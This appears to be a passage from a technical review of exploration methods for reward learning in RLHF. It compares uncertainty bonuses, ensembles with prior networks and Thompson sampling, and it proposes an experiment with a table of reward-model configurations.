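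Some competing methods explore without an ensemble. In a linear model, the bonus that Zhang and colleagues calculate from past comparisons is proportional to the posterior standard deviation of the reward gap, assuming every comparison is an equally noisy measurement. An ensemble of linear heads would only estimate this quantity. In practice, they rescale the bonus to keep its typical size roughly constant during training, whereas a posterior would narrow. They still report consistent improvements over other methods, which suggests that knowing where data are relatively scarce may be enough to guide exploration.

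Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, do not estimate uncertainty at all. They prove that some earlier exploration bonuses have no effect on the language model under the usual penalty for moving away from its starting point. Their replacement favours answers that the starting model rarely gives, and generally outperformed these earlier methods. They describe training epistemic neural networks as requiring too much computation at this scale, although the small heads used by Asghari and colleagues suggest that this depends on the design.

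### An experiment that would separate the views

An experiment that varied the ensemble's accuracy separately from its optimism would distinguish the three views. This is feasible with a frozen backbone and small reward heads, because a long Markov-chain simulation could then provide nearly exact posterior samples for comparison. The experiment should use double Thompson sampling to choose queries, since the variance rule hardly responds to the overall size of the spread. Every run would use the same language model and simulated annotator.

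| Source of the reward models | What the run would test |
|---|---|
| Heads that differ only in their starting weights | Whether an ordinary ensemble is enough |
| Heads with prior networks | What the prior functions add |
| Heads with prior networks and matched label noise | What the correction adds |
| Markov-chain samples | How well a nearly exact posterior performs |
| Markov-chain samples with three times the spread | Whether optimism can replace accuracy |

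If ensembles with random priors are good approximate posteriors, the heads with prior networks should come close to the Markov-chain samples in both joint predictions and win rate, and the ordinary heads should do worse. If ensembles with random priors need correction, their joint predictions should differ clearly from the Markov-chain samples' predictions, and matched label noise should remove much of the difference.

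If optimism is what matters, tripling the spread should make the joint predictions worse without slowing the rise in win rate much. Across all runs, learning should depend on how many members overestimate the best answer's lead over a fixed reference answer. The experimenter can count these members because the simulator's true rewards are known. Measuring the lead instead of the raw reward cancels the arbitrary offset in each member's scores.

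Freezing the backbone makes this comparison possible but leaves out the errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found. A second experiment could repeat the runs with several separately pretrained backbones and score answers twice as long as any in the training data. If prior networks make the members disagree about those answers, pessimism can lower their scores. If every member still prefers the longer answers, adding more members of the same kind won't help.
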